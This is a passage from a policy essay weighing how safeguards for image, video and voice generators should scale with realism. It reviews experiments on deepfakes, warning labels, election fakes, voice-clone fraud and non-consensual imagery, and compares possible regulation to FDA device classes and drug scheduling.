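The effect on voting was less consistent. The stories about one politician, Mary Lou McDonald, didn't affect people's willingness to vote for her. For the other, Simon Harris, Hedrih reports that willingness to vote for him fell 23% after the better video and 31% after the audio alone, so the richer, more realistic version did less damage. The largest drop in the paper's abstract is 20%, so these figures may not be exact. The researchers concluded that the deepfakes weren't consistently more effective than plain text.

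Two experiments from 2026 also make it hard to rank the modalities. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video about foreign policy with a long text, the long text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The video changed policy preferences about as much as the long text alone and slightly less than the text with images. All three changed preferences more than the short text, so the amount of detail seems to have mattered more than the medium. These were survey scenarios rather than attempts at deception, so they provide limited evidence about fakes.

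Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false stories about the missing flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The stories came as text, with AI-generated images, or with real video taken out of context. Such video is fully realistic and requires no generative model. For Ukraine, people found the real video more credible than text, and the gap between real video and AI images was smaller.

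People may also be getting harder to fool with pictures. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), AI-written text was more credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, while scepticism about deepfakes and other visual fakes grew. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026), Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, attribute the scepticism to public awareness and to crude fakes that people now ridicule, such as hands with seven fingers.

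Their explanation may not hold for the newest models, which rarely make such mistakes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that research takes years while the technology changes in months, and that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe.

Interactive text can persuade strongly without realism. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared chatbots with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The chatbots were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. In the last study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save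 the Children.

The advantage seems to have come from giving people a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A chatbot can also answer a person's particular doubts, which a video made in advance cannot do, however good it looks. A rule that makes safeguards stricter from text up to video with sound would therefore apply the weakest safeguards to the most persuasive system in these experiments. But a video can appear to show a senator taking a bribe, which is different from a chatbot arguing that the senator is corrupt.

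### Fakes that come with a warning

If a fake did harm only by deceiving people, telling viewers it was fake should remove the harm. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether such warnings work in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official in a bar admit to taking a bribe. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

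The second experiment compared a real recording of an actor with a deepfake that put another man's face on the actor. The percentages below are for people who judged the official guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Control video | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
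| Deepfake, warning that this video was one | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% |

The specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect compared with the control. People who ignored the warning don't fully explain the rest. Clark and Lewandowsky found that 44.7% of participants who had seen either warning and said they believed the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty. In the third experiment, which used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the specific warning reduced the share from 87.5% to 56.0%.

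Another possible explanation for these results is that some participants treated the confession as part of a story, much as a film audience accepts that a character is a murderer. The official was fictional, so everything participants knew about him came from the experiment. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each row of the table.

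Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, got a similar result with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and some then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. The accusation made people think the politician was guiltier, and a warning reduced the effect without eliminating it. The written account gave participants something besides the video to base their judgement on, and a control group read it without seeing the video, but the case was still fictional.

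Spearing and colleagues also gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent. They expected participants to find the Indian-accented version less credible, but participants found it more credible and less likely to be fake. One possible reason is that British listeners notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when the accent is familiar. The same software may therefore seem more realistic to some audiences than to others, which is another problem for any rule that gives a model one realism score.

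*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that used real politicians. In 2021, Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed manipulated videos to adults in the United States and the Netherlands, as part of a study with more than 3,000 participants. One video made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathize with the Capitol rioters. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than real speeches but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks made people more doubtful of the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week.

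The fakes in that study hurt their targets even though they had small visual glitches and used voice actors. To do this, the fakers needed control over whose face appeared and what the person seemed to say. More realism might still have made the damage larger or longer-lasting, since Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers relied on the deepfake much more when nobody told them it was fake.

Labels on text can fail even when readers believe them. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, 92% of participants believed the label saying who or what had written a message, but the label didn't change how persuasive the message was. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a recording of a confession is worthless as evidence if the confession never took place.

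### Elections and the cheaper alternatives

In laboratory experiments, researchers show the fake directly to participants. In an election, someone has to make the fake, spread it and find an audience that cares, and making a convincing picture may be the easiest of these steps.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviewed every case in a database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were parodies, and in one, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

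People make "cheap fakes" with ordinary editing or by acting something out. Somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content.

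Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation was that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People readily accept false stories that fit what they already think, so a crude fake is enough for them, and even a polished one is unlikely to persuade people who disagree. This argument counts only marginal harm, meaning the harm that a new tool adds to what people could already do.

Later work supports much of this. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) analyzed a separate database of incidents and found that most political deepfakes did not aim to mislead. Many were absurd jokes or attempts to improve a candidate's image. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators often made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone, because hidden attacks carried legal and reputational risks. A lack of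 realism was not what held these creators back. Weikmann's *Beyond Credibility* likewise cites research finding that most visual disinformation in circulation required no advanced technology.

Comparing the price of a single fake leaves out time, skill and volume. The magician who made the fake Biden call said it took 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a good impersonator might have done the job for a few hundred dollars. Finding a willing impersonator is a small obstacle for one call, but a large one for a thousand different calls in the voices of a thousand local officials. Nobody could have hired enough debaters to match Hackenburg's chatbots in millions of private conversations.

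The databases are also incomplete, and they cover 2024, when AI video was much worse. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe a more recent case from the war in Iran, in which a former French ambassador to Israel shared an AI-generated video of missiles destroying buildings in Tel Aviv in March 2026. The video, one of hundreds of such clips on X during the conflict, fooled someone with expert knowledge of the country. But Kapoor and Narayanan had noted that even video game footage can spread successfully as misinformation. AI may have increased the number of fake war videos more than the credibility of the best ones.

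### Fraud

Kapoor and Narayanan excluded four scam videos from their argument about politics because they thought a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. A scammer can't rely on partisans who want to believe the story. The victim has a strong reason to doubt it and may have only one chance to check it.

Many impersonation frauds do not need a cloned voice. Someone posing as a member of a bank's security team can use their own voice, because the customer has never heard the real employee. A text message from a "daughter with a new number" uses no voice at all. A clone is useful mainly when the victim knows how the person sounds, as with a relative, an employer or a celebrity. A loss total for all impersonation fraud would therefore overstate the losses due to cloning, even if every dollar were correctly recorded. A total for cloned-voice fraud alone would also overstate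 the added harm, because some of those victims would have paid after a text message or a call from a stranger claiming to be their grandson's lawyer.

Scam calls that use cloned voices are also hard to count, because a victim may never know whether the caller used software, was a good mimic or just sounded upset on a bad line.

For voices, control may now be a better trigger for stricter safeguards than realism. Listeners in the tests by Barrington and colleagues were not far above chance at spotting clones, so more natural speech can't make clones much harder to spot. A scammer posing as a victim's grandson would gain more from being able to clone his voice from a shorter recording, or from a service that doesn't ask whether he agreed. Fakes in live video calls have more room to improve, because the face must move, turn and respond without visible errors, so realism could still make a large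 difference there.

### Sexual images made without consent

A sexual deepfake can harm the woman it depicts without deceiving anyone. The classmates or colleagues who pass it around may know that it is fake, but they have still used her face to make her a sexual object in front of people she knows, and she can't control who sees the picture next. A visible "AI-generated" label corrects a false belief but doesn't give her back that control. The experiments on persuasion can't measure this injury because they test viewers rather than the person depicted.

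This injury therefore requires a likeness of a real person. A less realistic picture in which everybody recognizes a particular student injures her, while a photorealistic nude of an adult who doesn't exist injures no real person in this way. Of the three invented products described earlier, C, which animates anyone from a photo and a short recording, poses this risk to far more people than B, which makes better-looking video but accepts no uploads. Even A, the cartoon generator, would become dangerous if its developer allowed uploads without a filter.

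Realism still matters because a picture must be good enough for people to recognize the victim. A very convincing picture may also deceive an employer or parent, and it makes blackmail easier because the victim expects others to believe it. The damage to the victim's reputation could last even after a denial, as it did for the politicians in Hameleers's study. These are reasons to expect more realistic images to do more harm, but that harm adds to an injury the victim suffers anyway.

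Control over likeness also determines how many people can become victims. Each of the models of real people that Civitai banned imitated one individual, so users needed a separate model for each person. A tool that works from a single uploaded photo removes that step and extends the risk to people who are not famous. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were sceptical about political deepfakes, counted non-consensual sexual images among the real dangers of AI.

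### Trust in genuine recordings

Convincing fakes can also harm people by making them doubt what is real. A politician caught on camera can then say that the recording is AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Realism matters here in principle, since nobody could use this excuse if all fakes looked like cartoons. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) concluded that realistic AI videos of the kind found in short-form social feeds disrupt people's confidence in authentic videos.

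But calling an authentic video false can do some of the same damage as a fake. In a two-wave experiment (788 people in the second wave), Marquart, at the University of Copenhagen, told people that an authentic video was misinformation or disinformation. This lowered the video's credibility, and the effect lasted three days, but it did not change people's views on the policy in the video.

Warnings can have this effect too. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the real confession a deepfake, the share of viewers who found the official guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced the share to 82.1%. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, a false label had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

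Teaching people about AI may simply make them more suspicious. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin and Pantazi showed people videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce disinformation or art. Afterwards they called more news false, but were no better at telling true stories from false ones. In Murphy's experiment, which included no such lesson, a third of participants picked out a true story as fake.

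Loss of trust in video is hard to trace to any one model. People doubt videos because of what they have seen and heard about AI, including news reports about fakes they never watched. If several companies already offer realistic video, restricting one more will do little to restore trust. A reliable way to authenticate recordings would address the problem more directly than a limit on one company's generator.

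### Counting only the added harm

A simple calculation shows why realism can matter greatly in one case and hardly at all in another:

Added harm = (attempts × success rate × severity) − harm that existing tools would have caused anyway

Suppose scammers using existing voice-cloning tools make 1,000 attempts, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $5,000, for a total loss of $100,000. All the numbers here are invented. A developer then releases a new model that may be more realistic, easier to use or both. The last three rows of the table describe a different scam, in which the criminal must fool someone on a live video call and existing fakes nearly always fail.

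| Invented case | Attempts | Success rate | Total loss | Added loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Voice scam, existing tools | 1,000 | 2% | $100,000 | – |
| More realistic model | 1,000 | 3% | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Easier model | 10,000 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| More realistic and easier model | 10,000 | 3% | $1,500,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Video-call scam, existing tools | 1,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 | – |
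| More realistic model | 1,000 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $995,000 |
| Easier model | 10,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $45,000 |

In the voice scam, ease of use matters more than realism because it multiplies attempts by ten, while realism multiplies successes by only one and a half. In the video-call scam, realism matters more because it turns an attack that almost never works into one that often does. Developers should therefore worry most about realism when it is about to cross the threshold at which an attack starts to work often. Improvements well below or above that threshold make much less difference.

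Realism and ease of use also reinforce each other. In the voice scam, better realism costs victims another $50,000 at the old number of attempts, but another $500,000 if the tool is already easy to use. A modest gain in realism is more dangerous in a free app than in a research tool that few people can operate.

For sexual images, an attempt succeeds if people recognize the victim. Suppose existing tools lead to 100 attempts, 90% of which succeed, and each success causes 10 units of harm, for a total of 900. A more realistic model could raise the success rate to at most 100%, which would add 100 units if severity stayed the same. An app that needs only one photo might instead raise attempts to 2,000, which would add 17,100 units at the old success rate. Realism would have to make each image 20 times as harmful to have the same effect, which is possible for a particular victim but seems unlikely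 on average.

For election fakes, subtracting the harm that would have occurred without AI may leave little. If a campaign would otherwise have slowed down a real video for the same purpose, and voters would have reacted the same way, then using a new AI model instead adds no harm. This is Kapoor and Narayanan's argument expressed as a subtraction. It fails if AI lets the campaign make many more fakes and those fakes reach new viewers.

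The formula is too simple in at least one respect, because its success rate stays the same however many attempts are made. Ten times as many scam calls would reach some of the same people, and the public would become more wary. If the success rate in the voice scam fell from 2% to 1%, the easier model would still add $400,000. A fall to 0.2% would cancel the increase.

The subtraction creates a more serious difficulty when several companies release similar models. Suppose ten developers release equally easy voice cloners within a few months, and scammers would use any of the other nine if one were missing. Each developer can correctly say that its product adds almost nothing to the harm, yet together the ten products add $900,000. OpenAI met an early version of this problem with GPT-2, when other groups replicated the model and made OpenAI's restraint less useful. Basing safeguards on added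 harm therefore requires deciding whether to compare a model with its competitors or with a world in which no developer had released one.

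## What would medical device classes require of these models?

Regulators of medical devices also have to decide what to compare a new product with. In the United States, makers of most devices that need review before sale get them to market by showing that they are about as safe as something already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs this system, sorts devices into three classes with increasingly strict controls. A device's class depends on which controls would make it reasonably safe for a stated use, not on how sophisticated it is. The classes are therefore an imperfect model for tightening safeguards on image, video and voice generators as their output becomes more realistic.

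### How a device gets its class

Classification starts with the intended use, which the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes as the maker's general purpose for the product, as shown by its claims, the product's design or how the maker sells it. A scalpel, for example, is for cutting tissue. If the label adds "for making incisions in the cornea", the scalpel has a more specific indication for use, which can also affect its class, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. The agency has already classified about 1,700 types of device, so a manufacturer usually looks for the type that matches its product.

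The legal definitions of the classes are in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*:

- Class I: General controls are enough. These include registering the company, listing the product, following quality rules, and reporting injuries and corrections. About 74% of Class I devices are exempt from notifying the FDA before sale.
- Class II: General controls are not enough, but regulators know enough to write special controls for that type of device, such as a performance standard, a patient registry or monitoring after sale.
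- Class III: Regulators lack the information to conclude that general and special controls would be enough, and the stakes are high, because the device supports life, is important for preventing serious harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk. The maker needs premarket approval, for which it must present evidence that the device is safe and effective.

A device therefore ends up in Class III partly because the FDA doesn't know whether special controls would be enough. If the FDA later learns that they would be, it can move the device to Class II, even though the device hasn't changed. A new and complicated device can also start in Class II if its hazards are easy to control.

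Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the law. The maker chooses an earlier device, called the predicate, and tries to show "substantial equivalence":

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
2. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is equivalent.
3. If its technology differs, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

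A device that is equivalent to its predicate takes the predicate's class. A device found not equivalent goes into Class III, even if it is fairly harmless, according to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). The De Novo route exists for low- and moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate. The FDA reviews the evidence, puts the new type of device in Class I or II and writes any special controls it needs. Later devices can then use it as their predicate.

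For medical software, regulators also have a matrix that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published in 2014. It categorizes software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role that the software's information plays in care, with Category IV as the highest.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical decisions | Software informs clinical decisions |
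|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses a stroke from a scan is in Category IV, but software that only moves suspicious scans up a doctor's queue is in Category III, even if it runs the same model. These categories are separate from the three US classes, but both systems classify software by its use rather than its technical sophistication.

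The quality of a picture can be a misleading guide to its medical value. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of liver scans in which radiologists rated AI-processed images slightly higher in quality than conventional ones (3.6 out of 5 against 3.4), but found only 136 of 161 tumors in them, compared with 159 in the conventional images. The AI scans also used less radiation, so the study can't show how much of the difference in detection was due to the AI. Still, choosing between the two methods by image quality would have meant choosing the one that missed more tumors.

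### Classifying products A, B and C

None of the three invented products is a medical device, so classifying them means replacing illness and injury with the harms that these models can do, such as fraud and sexual abuse. The FDA considers risks to the patient and the user, but this classification must also count harm to people who may never have used the product, such as the victim of a deepfake. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes the users of an AI system from its "subjects", the people they use it on.

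Product A, the cartoon generator, could be in Class I. Its developer would register the product, keep records of tests and complaints, and report serious incidents. It probably wouldn't need to submit anything before release. This assumes the model can't make sexual images of real people, for instance because the developer removed such material from the training data. If A relies on a filter instead, somebody has to set a minimum recall, meaning the share of these images the filter must catch. That minimum is a performance standard, which is a special control, so A would move to Class II even though it only makes cartoons.

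Product B, which makes photorealistic video with sound but takes no uploads, fits Class II. Its special controls would likely include a filter for public figures, a watermark that survives ordinary compression, and monitoring after release. The first product of this kind would take the De Novo route. Its developer would test the controls, and the regulator would set the minimum test results for later products.

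Product C animates anyone from a photo and 15 seconds of speech, so its class depends on its consent check. If users only have to tick a box, nobody has good grounds to think the controls are sufficient, and C belongs in Class III. If a developer then showed that requiring a live recording, matched to the face and voice, kept out nearly all impostors, C could move down to Class II, even if its clips had become more realistic.

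The amount of testing would depend on the failure rate the regulator would accept. Suppose it wanted to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of impostors got past C's consent check. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so about 300 attempts without a failure would be enough. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000. Testers would also have to measure how often the check rejected the right person, including patients who can no longer read a script aloud.

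| Product | Likely class | Evidence before release | Changes that would need new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I, or II if it depends on a filter | None to submit in Class I; recall of the filter in Class II | Uploads of people; a photorealistic style |
| B | II | Recall on prompts for public figures; detection of the watermark after cropping and compression | Uploads of faces or voices; a looser rule on public figures; use in live calls |
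| C | III until a consent check proves reliable | Share of impostors admitted and genuine users rejected; a trial with a limited group; evidence of benefit | A weaker consent check; cloning from a shorter recording; use in live calls |

The last column follows the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), which requires new data when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or when the maker wants to sell it for a new use. B's developer could make its images sharper without a full review if tests showed that the filter and watermark still worked. Adding an upload button would require a review even if the images stayed the same. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have needed a review before it ended ChatGPT's block on public figures in 2025, and another before it let Sora users animate photos of friends in 2026, even though the Sora change didn't involve a new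 model.

Routine updates could follow a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes future changes and the tests for them in its original submission, and can then make those changes without another submission. B's developer might use such a plan to retrain its filters. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) doubts that these plans suit AI, because retraining even one layer of a model can change its accuracy unpredictably.

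### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA regulates products that have a medical use. It generally does not treat foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on, as medical devices. Applied to generative media, this approach could put B and C in different classes even if they ran the same model.

But B is itself a general-purpose product. Its users can make a film scene, an advertisement or a false news report, and its developer can honestly say that it is for "creative video". No single cell of a risk matrix would fit B, because how serious the harm is and what role the video plays depend on what the user does with the video.

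The FDA has a milder version of this problem. Its 2024 paper describes a hypothetical app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs, which the agency would usually leave alone because the risk is low. If the app used a generative model, it might start recommending other treatments, a function the FDA regulates. The agency acknowledges that it has trouble classifying products whose uses are broad or hard to contain.

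Deliberate misuse is a bigger difficulty. Device review mostly addresses product failures, such as a scanner missing a tumor, but a deepfake generator can do the most harm when it produces exactly what its user asked for. Greater realism would count as an improvement in C's effectiveness, but it would also help anyone who got past the consent check. Drug schedules are a closer fit for this problem because they take abuse potential into account.

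Misuse also makes test results less reliable for these models than for tumor scanners, because people share ways of getting past filters. The 300 attempts on C's consent check would be good evidence only as long as real impostors used much the same tricks as the testers.

Medical devices also have unapproved uses. Kim worries that doctors will start using software as a diagnostic tool when the FDA has cleared it only to flag possible strokes for urgent review. Those doctors are at least trying to help their patients, and they could lose their licenses. The U.S. Code (2010) lets the FDA require a licensed practitioner's authorization, or set other conditions on sale and use, for devices with a "potentiality for harmful effect". A regulator with similar power could limit C to hospitals and film studios with verified accounts, although an employee could still misuse it.

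Device classification works much better for tools with one obvious purpose. If an app is advertised as making a fake nude from any uploaded photo, its intended use is clear. A regulator could refuse approval because the harm to the people in the photos outweighs any benefit to users.

### How chains of equivalence let products drift

When Congress created the device system in 1976, a House committee wrote that regulators should interpret "substantial equivalence" narrowly where safety required it, but not where the differences between devices were unrelated to safety (quoted in the FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*). The committee did not want to force every slightly altered device through a full review. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro still defends equivalence as the right approach for most devices, and reports that about 98% of devices that need review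 take this route.

A device can become a predicate without having gone through a full review itself. Each device only has to resemble an earlier one, so a long series of small differences can produce something very unlike the original. Kim traces WRDensity, AI software from 2020 that assesses breast density, back through a chain of predicates that includes devices without AI. The chain can't be followed to its beginning because the FDA kept no predicate records for it from before 1991. A device can also combine several predicates. One hip replacement had six, none of which had all of its functions.

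Kim describes the 510(k) route as having no testing requirements. Delfino and colleagues, who work at the FDA but were giving their own views, say that performance data must support the use stated in the submission. Even so, many imaging devices have very general indications, and their makers usually don't supply data on each medical task. A scanner indicated for "the entire body" may never have been tested on the kind of small lesion a particular doctor is looking for.

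OpenAI's recent system cards partly resemble these chains. The cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 each describe a safety system that builds on the previous version's. Keeping safeguards that worked is reasonable, and OpenAI also added new ones. But comparing each release only with the last one can hide a gradual decline. Suppose each of five releases lets through 10% more harmful images than the one before, and the developer's test is too small to detect the difference. Every release seems equivalent to its predecessor, yet the fifth lets through 61% more than the original. The developer could catch this by also testing each release against the original.

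A 510(k) review is stricter than a system card in that an outside reviewer can reject the developer's comparison. If B's developer added face uploads, the reviewer could object that the new version raised a different question of safety, namely whether the person in the photo had consented. B without uploads would then no longer be a valid predicate. In its own system card, the developer can describe the same change as an added feature with a filter.

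Kim suggests that an AI device should be able to claim an earlier device as its predicate only if it performs at least as well on recent data that its developer did not use for training. A similar rule for image generators would require fresh attempts to get past the filters of both the earlier and newer versions.

### Should AI need approval before release?

Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts to consider whether this approach would suit foundation models. It concluded that these models are at least as complex as Class III devices, are more novel, and may pose risks just as severe. It recommended requiring approval before release, with independent audits, so that developers would have to show that a model is safe instead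 of regulators having to show afterwards that it is dangerous. It also recommended that developers make their models' output detectable.

AI Now did not endorse a new agency but agreed that review before sale is powerful. Companies have the strongest reason to cooperate when they need permission to enter the market, and the FDA has much less influence once a product is on sale. Requiring approval also forces companies to learn about their products. A developer that needed approval for C would have to measure how often impostors beat its consent check, which it might otherwise choose not to do.

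The two institutes disagree about where regulators should require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted it for foundation models, and again for products in high-risk areas. AI Now thought FDA-style review worked best for products, because nobody can list every harm a general model might do. For generative media, AI Now has the better argument when the developer hosts the model, since uploads, consent checks and account rules are all features of the product. If the developer plans to publish the weights, however, a regulator has to review the model itself, because other people can later build products from it without asking anyone.

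*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for the most capable general models, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need permission to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would plan an experiment for each. The company would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would allow release, under stated conditions, if the model met every requirement.

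The proposal acknowledges that a computing threshold might also cover safe models. For generative media, the threshold could also miss dangerous ones, because a voice cloner can need far less computing power than a leading language model and still imitate someone well enough to fool their grandparents.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), identified deeper problems with approval. Regulators would struggle to define the product, the possible harms are very uncertain, and many companies and users play a part in making a model harmful. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable. Uncertainty about harms is a weaker objection for generative media, because the main harms of deepfakes are fairly well known by now, but a regulator would still have trouble deciding whether to review the model, the app or the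 filter.

Approval is also expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the cost could favor large companies, and that a regulator might come to depend on the industry for expertise. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considered lighter measures in *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024). Developers of limited-risk systems could notify a regulator before release, as the makers of most Class II devices do, and victims could report harm to a public database like the FDA's. Even notification could slow development, and a badly run database could fill with trivial reports.

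The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval because it expects companies to capture the regulator and politicians to use the process to punish companies they dislike. It considers retaliation especially likely for products that make expressive content. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for image and video generators, since an official could delay a model because people could use it to mock the president. But Cato preferred a process set by Congress to the informal one used in 2026, when the White House applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models without publishing a standard for model safety. A statutory regulator would at least have to give reasons that the company could challenge.

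### Device classes and AI in medicine

The FDA has put few AI devices in Class III, its highest-risk class, which is a reason to check how well device classes have worked for medical AI before copying them for deepfakes. Kim counted 1,247 AI devices that the FDA had allowed on the market. Of these, 1,195 (96%) came through the 510(k) route and only 16 (1.3%) were in Class III, compared with 22% of all devices that needed review from 2016 to 2024. Kim thinks a larger share of AI devices than of older technology should be classified as high-risk, because AI is new and nobody can fully trace how it reaches its results.

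Kim points out that software for analyzing snoring is in the same class as software for assessing a stroke. Two products can reasonably share Class II and have very different special controls, as long as those controls make each one safe. Kim's stronger evidence is that the controls are often missing. The five largest categories of AI device contain nearly half of all such devices, and none of the five has special controls relevant to AI. Kim also cites a review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology did worse on data from outside their development datasets. If a regulator put B in Class II without writing special controls, the classification would do little to make B safe.

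Kim's more radical proposals are to regulate medical AI as a drug and test it on the people it is meant for, or to create a new center within the FDA. Either approach would rely more on how a system performs and less on whether its design resembles an earlier one.

In August 2026 the FDA asked whether generative AI needed a different approach, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is a request for comments, which closed on October 19, and doesn't change any rules. It proposes a grid with two axes, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first is what the AI does, from giving information that directs no action to acting with full autonomy. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

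The FDA is also considering a "competency-based approach", loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of its knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, for example by running the device alongside doctors without letting it affect treatment. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the FDA suggests comparing many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

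Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, notes that the paper doesn't explain how developers should set requirements for a product whose output varies, although any pass mark depends on those requirements. Lenz also says the FDA has previously offered to accept later monitoring in place of earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

Competency tests would suit B and C better than a comparison with an older product. Testers could ask B to fake the arrest of a well-known politician and see how often it complied, then repeat the test during a limited release. They could also compare B with human video editors given the same request. The proposed grid would be less useful, because a user who asked for a convincing fake arrest would not consider it a wrong output. Monitoring could make up for gaps in the early tests as long as the developer hosted the model.

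## What would drug schedules require of these models?

Device reviewers mostly look for products that fail, but drug regulators also have to deal with products that work as expected for the wrong person. Morphine relieves pain after surgery, but it also gives a high to someone who stole it. Under the US Controlled Substances Act of 1970, officials sort such drugs into five schedules that determine who may make, sell and possess them. A realistic video generator poses a similar problem, because its realism helps blackmailers as well as film-makers.

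### How a drug gets its schedule

A drug's schedule depends on its potential for abuse compared with other drugs, whether it has a "currently accepted medical use", and how safe it is or how strongly people come to depend on it. Schedule I is the strictest, unlike in the device classes, where Class III is the strictest.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Example |
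|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | May lead to severe dependence | Fentanyl |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Valium |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Cough medicines with a little codeine |

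Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, see only three models of control in the federal drug scheduling system. The government bans Schedule I drugs outside approved research. Patients can get drugs in Schedules II to V by prescription, with lighter checks at each step down. Stores can sell unscheduled substances such as caffeine under ordinary consumer law. Congress wrote the controls for each schedule, so officials can only choose among fixed sets of controls.

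Before choosing, they must consider eight factors:

1. The drug's actual or relative potential for abuse.
2. Scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect.
3. The state of scientific knowledge about it.
4. Its history and current pattern of abuse.
5. The scope, duration and significance of abuse.
6. The risk to public health.
7. The risk of psychological or physical dependence.
8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug that is already controlled.

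Three of the eight factors are about abuse and overlap heavily. Lawrence and Pozen cite an old federal health department memorandum that called the factors "for the most part vague and redundant".

Congress divided drug scheduling decisions between two departments. The Attorney General has the final decision, and has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) since 1973. But the DEA must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation, and if HHS recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the DEA cannot control it. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025) argues that HHS's other scientific recommendations should bind the DEA throughout the process. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2024 that these recommendations bind the DEA only until it begins formal rulemaking, and deserve "significant deference" after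 that.

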